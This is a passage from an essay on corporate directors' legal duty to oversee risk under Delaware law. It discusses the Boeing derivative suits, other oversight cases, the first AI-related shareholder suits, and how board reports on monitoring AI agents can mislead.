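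Zurn let the claim proceed on both grounds, the missing system and the ignored warning. The judge relied partly on an email that director Arthur Collins wrote after the second crash to show that the directors knew they were falling short. Collins proposed devoting a whole meeting to quality and recalled that another company's board had begun every meeting with product safety. The email is fairly weak evidence of what directors knew before the crashes, and using it could discourage others from writing such emails. The lead director's press interviews are more damaging. He said that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the planes, but the complaint alleged that neither was true.

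The funds had not proved any of this. At that stage a judge accepts a complaint's specific allegations as true and asks whether they would support a claim. But the funds had already used their right as shareholders to obtain more than 44,000 internal documents from Boeing. Zurn inferred that if those documents contained no evidence in the directors' favour on some point, none existed. A board that discussed safety but left it out of the minutes would therefore look much as if it had never discussed it. In *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), the law firm Weil Gotshal therefore advised directors to document their oversight in a form that shareholders can obtain.

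The parties settled in November 2021, so no court decided whether the directors acted in bad faith. Boeing received $237.5 million. It also agreed to give its board regular safety reports, have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and keep the roles of chair and chief executive separate. Companies usually insure their directors against such claims, so directors may pay nothing even when a settlement is large. Muilenburg had lost his job in December 2019 but kept share awards worth about $38.6 million. Zurn dismissed the claim over those awards and the claims against Boeing's officers.

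### Officers and hackers

In January 2023, Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. The case involved a former head of human resources at McDonald's and complaints of sexual harassment. An officer's duty mostly covers their own area and includes reporting serious warnings to those above them. If the retailer were a Delaware company and its head of personnel knew that the hiring tool was unlawfully rejecting older applicants, that officer could be liable for keeping quiet, even if the directors knew nothing.

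In March 2023 the same court dismissed the claim against McDonald's directors, who had responded to the complaints. Courts presume that directors choose their response to a warning in good faith, so a failed response is not normally a breach.

The SolarWinds case involved software, though not AI. Hackers had hidden malicious code in an update that the company sent to its customers. The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholders' claim in 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in 2023. The Chancery judge reasoned that how much effort to put into keeping criminals out is a business decision when no law requires a particular level of protection. He added that no Delaware case had imposed liability solely for failing to monitor a business risk.

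That distinction would divide AI systems mostly by which laws apply to their use, and little by their technology. No law requires a supervisor to approve refunds above $1,000, so bad refunds are mostly a business risk. A hiring tool that discriminates, or a trading agent without the order limits that brokers must have, may put the company in breach of the law. Directors can't choose to accept a breach, and ignoring a warning about one would put them at much greater risk of personal liability than ignoring a warning about bad refunds.

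### The second Boeing case

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts to make a repair, had not put them back, and had made no record of removing them. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 the same judge dismissed the case. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, described a board that had changed a great deal:

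| | Before the 2018 crash, as alleged | Before the 2024 accident |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | None responsible for aircraft safety | A safety committee, which met at least 23 times from January 2022 to July 2024 |
| Board meetings | Often no mention of safety | Safety discussed at every meeting |
| Reports | At managers' discretion | Regular reports on defects, incidents and repairs |
| Employees' warnings | No route to the board | Updates on a programme for reporting concerns |
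| After the accident | Optional call after 25 days | Committee met within a day |

The shareholders argued that the board had ignored dozens of red flags, and spent 95 pages of their complaint describing reports the board had received. Zurn answered that this risked turning the good practice of reporting to the board into evidence of disloyalty. A red flag has to show that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, and make the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. It must also resemble what later went wrong, so reports of debris left inside aircraft did not count as a warning about missing bolts.

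Boeing's workers sometimes certified manufacturing steps incorrectly, and in 2023 managers told the board that their efforts to fix this had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn did not treat this as a red flag, because managers were still looking for causes, retraining staff and reporting the results. The decision protects boards that monitor a problem and keep working on it, so a board can satisfy the law while the problem continues for years.

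It may also reward vague reports, because a director who asks for details and learns more about the company can become easier to sue. Boeing's directors had learned that the Federal Aviation Administration had sent the company letters of investigation, but the complaint did not show that they knew what the letters were about. Zurn therefore did not count the letters as warnings about missing repair records.

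### Alerts that reach directors and alerts that don't

Suppose the retailer is a Delaware company and uses its hiring tool in the United States, where age discrimination is illegal. Monitoring software raises an alert because the tool selects older applicants much less often than younger ones.

If the alert goes to the board and the minutes show no question or decision, that record is evidence that the directors knew and did nothing. If the alert stays in the personnel department, the directors can truthfully say they did not know, but a court could treat the lack of any requirement to tell them as evidence that the board had no reporting system. A single hiring tool is probably not mission critical to a retailer, so that gap alone might not be enough to make the directors liable. The directors of a driverless taxi company would be in a much worse position if they never heard about faults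 in its cars' software.

Directors face legal risk with or without a reporting system, but the risk is much greater without one. Directors who receive an alert can protect themselves by responding, for example by ordering managers to suspend the tool and report back in a month. Directors without a system have no evidence of oversight to offer in their defense. It is therefore bad legal advice to keep bad news from the board, at least for serious risks.

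If the retailer forwarded every alert, the board would receive thousands and could not find the few that matter. Boeing's rule was to inform the board or its safety committee of serious safety incidents within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. The retailer could use a similar rule for a short list of events, such as suspected discrimination, a policy engine that stops working, or losses above a set amount, and leave everything else for the regular report.

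### Does AI widen directors' exposure?

The law firm Fenwick tells directors that courts have increasingly extended the duty of oversight to technology risks, and another firm, Akerman, treats AI as a new stage in the duty's development. There is a reasonable case for this view. As companies depend more on AI, more of its failures become mission critical. New laws also turn some business risks into legal ones, and monitoring software leaves a dated record of what the company knew.

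The reply is that none of this makes bad faith much easier to prove. SolarWinds also concerned technology, and the shareholders lost. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) concludes that such claims remain difficult even after events that make headlines. The law firm Fried Frank goes further in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

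The reply is stronger for companies whose boards have some system in place. Claims can still get past the first stage, as they largely did in September 2025 against directors and officers of the drug maker Teligent, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026). In July 2025 an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial. It was perhaps the first oversight claim against a public company director to get that far, according to a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The parties settled on the second day, so that case produced no verdict either.

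As of May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. But shareholders have begun to sue over AI in federal courts elsewhere:

| Company | Filed | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | April 2026, California | Directors let the company infringe copyright when developing AI |
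| Microsoft | June 2026, Washington State | Directors knowingly allowed copyright infringement and misled shareholders about AI |
| Alphabet | 2026, California | Directors ignored red flags about unlawful training on creative works, images and voiceprints |

The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' liability and insurance, covered the first two suits, and Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* covered the third. All three suits are about how companies trained their models, and none tests whether a board must monitor an AI agent while it runs.

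The Microsoft complaint alleges that the board "received regular reports" and approved the key decisions on AI. Six weeks later, Zurn refused to treat Boeing's regular reports as evidence of bad faith. The comparison has limits, because Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State and copyright infringement would be a breach of the law rather than a business risk. *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door* (Tian, 2026) argues that the chipmaker's directors also risk an oversight suit by deferring to their chief executive.

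### What boards do about AI

Lawyers at Alston & Bird write in the Law360 article *How Boards Can Shrink The AI Governance Gap* that most companies have adopted AI without governance structures to match or directors who understand it well enough. That is plausible, though law firms benefit if boards believe it.

Companies' disclosures are weak evidence of what their boards do. A company can announce that its audit committee oversees AI without saying what information the committee receives, just as Boeing could truthfully have announced before the crashes that its audit committee oversaw risk.

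State of AI's *Board Fiduciary Duty in the AI Era* reports that Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, used its 2026 guidelines to call on companies that develop or use AI to disclose the board's role in overseeing it and how directors learn about it. If poor oversight of AI has caused material harm, Glass Lewis may recommend voting against the directors responsible. Such a vote is a consequence in Bovens' sense, and shareholders can impose it without proving bad faith. But the voting policy, like a lawsuit, applies only after the harm. In December 2025 an advisory committee also recommended that the SEC require companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI, though the recommendation does not bind the SEC or any company.

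Financial supervisors can ask questions earlier. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published draft guidelines on AI risk for banks, insurers and other financial firms. The draft makes the board and senior management responsible for overseeing that risk. Each firm would keep an inventory of its AI and rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Controls such as human oversight, testing and monitoring would depend on the rating. MAS proposed a transition period of 12 months from the issue of the final guidelines.

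MAS considers how well a firm follows its guidelines when it assesses the firm's risk, although the guidelines are not law in themselves. It could therefore ask a bank's directors for the inventory while everything was still working, whereas a Delaware judge usually sees a board's records only after a serious failure.

### What a useful board report shows

After the 2026 ruling, the law firm Debevoise advised boards in *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) to assign responsibility for mission-critical risks clearly and to keep a record, made at the time, of how directors engaged with them. A report on AI should therefore name an executive for each problem and leave room for the board's decision. The retailer's report for one quarter might contain these figures:

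| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | The policy engine checks 9 of 12 known AI systems |
| Blocked actions | 140, up from 90 |
| Overrides | Supervisors refused 12 of 1,000 held refunds, and managers released 6 blocked actions |
| Overdue alerts | 4, the oldest by 20 days |
| Stop mechanism | Staff stopped the refund agent in 40 seconds in a test |
| Unresolved audit findings | 3, the oldest from 14 months ago |

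Each of these can be accurate and still mislead. Nine of 12 systems is 75%, but if the other three send $8 million of the $10 million that AI systems pay out, the engine checks only 20% of the money. The report should name those three systems and explain why the engine doesn't check them. The 12 also include only the systems the retailer knows about, and its inventory may be incomplete, as the IRS's was.

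The number of blocked actions may rise because the agents are behaving worse, because someone tightened a rule, or because there is more work. If the agents proposed 30,000 actions last quarter and 70,000 this quarter, the share blocked fell from 0.3% to 0.2% even though the number blocked rose. The number of blocked actions also leaves out every bad action that the engine allowed. A fall to zero could mean that the engine had stopped running, so someone would need to check that before treating it as good news.

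Supervisors refused 1.2% of the held refunds, either because nearly all the refunds were correct or because they approved almost everything without looking. To find out which, the retailer could add 20 refunds with obvious errors to the queue, with a safeguard that prevents payment, and report how many the supervisors caught. Managers also released six blocked actions. The engine may have blocked them by mistake, or managers may have been getting around a rule they disliked, so the board should see who released each one and why.

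Managers can reduce the number of overdue alerts by extending deadlines or closing alerts without fixing anything. The count also excludes alerts without deadlines. It would not have included Knight Capital's 97 error emails, because nobody was assigned to read them. One alert about possible discrimination may matter more than the other three together, so the report should describe serious alerts individually.

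A stop test is most reassuring when it resembles a real emergency. If engineers knew about the test in advance and ran it on a quiet Sunday morning, stopping the agent on a busy Friday night may take far longer than 40 seconds. The test should include the time it takes to reach someone with the authority to stop the agent. It should also check what happens to refunds already on their way to the payment provider, because stopping the agent may not stop them.

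The number of unresolved audit findings can be low because managers fixed the problems or because auditors stopped looking. The Australian tax office carried out no organisation-wide internal audit of AI for more than a year and a half, so a report of unresolved findings would have shown no new ones from such audits in that time. The board should also see which systems internal audit examined and when. A finding should stay open until an auditor has tested the fix, even if the responsible manager considers it finished.
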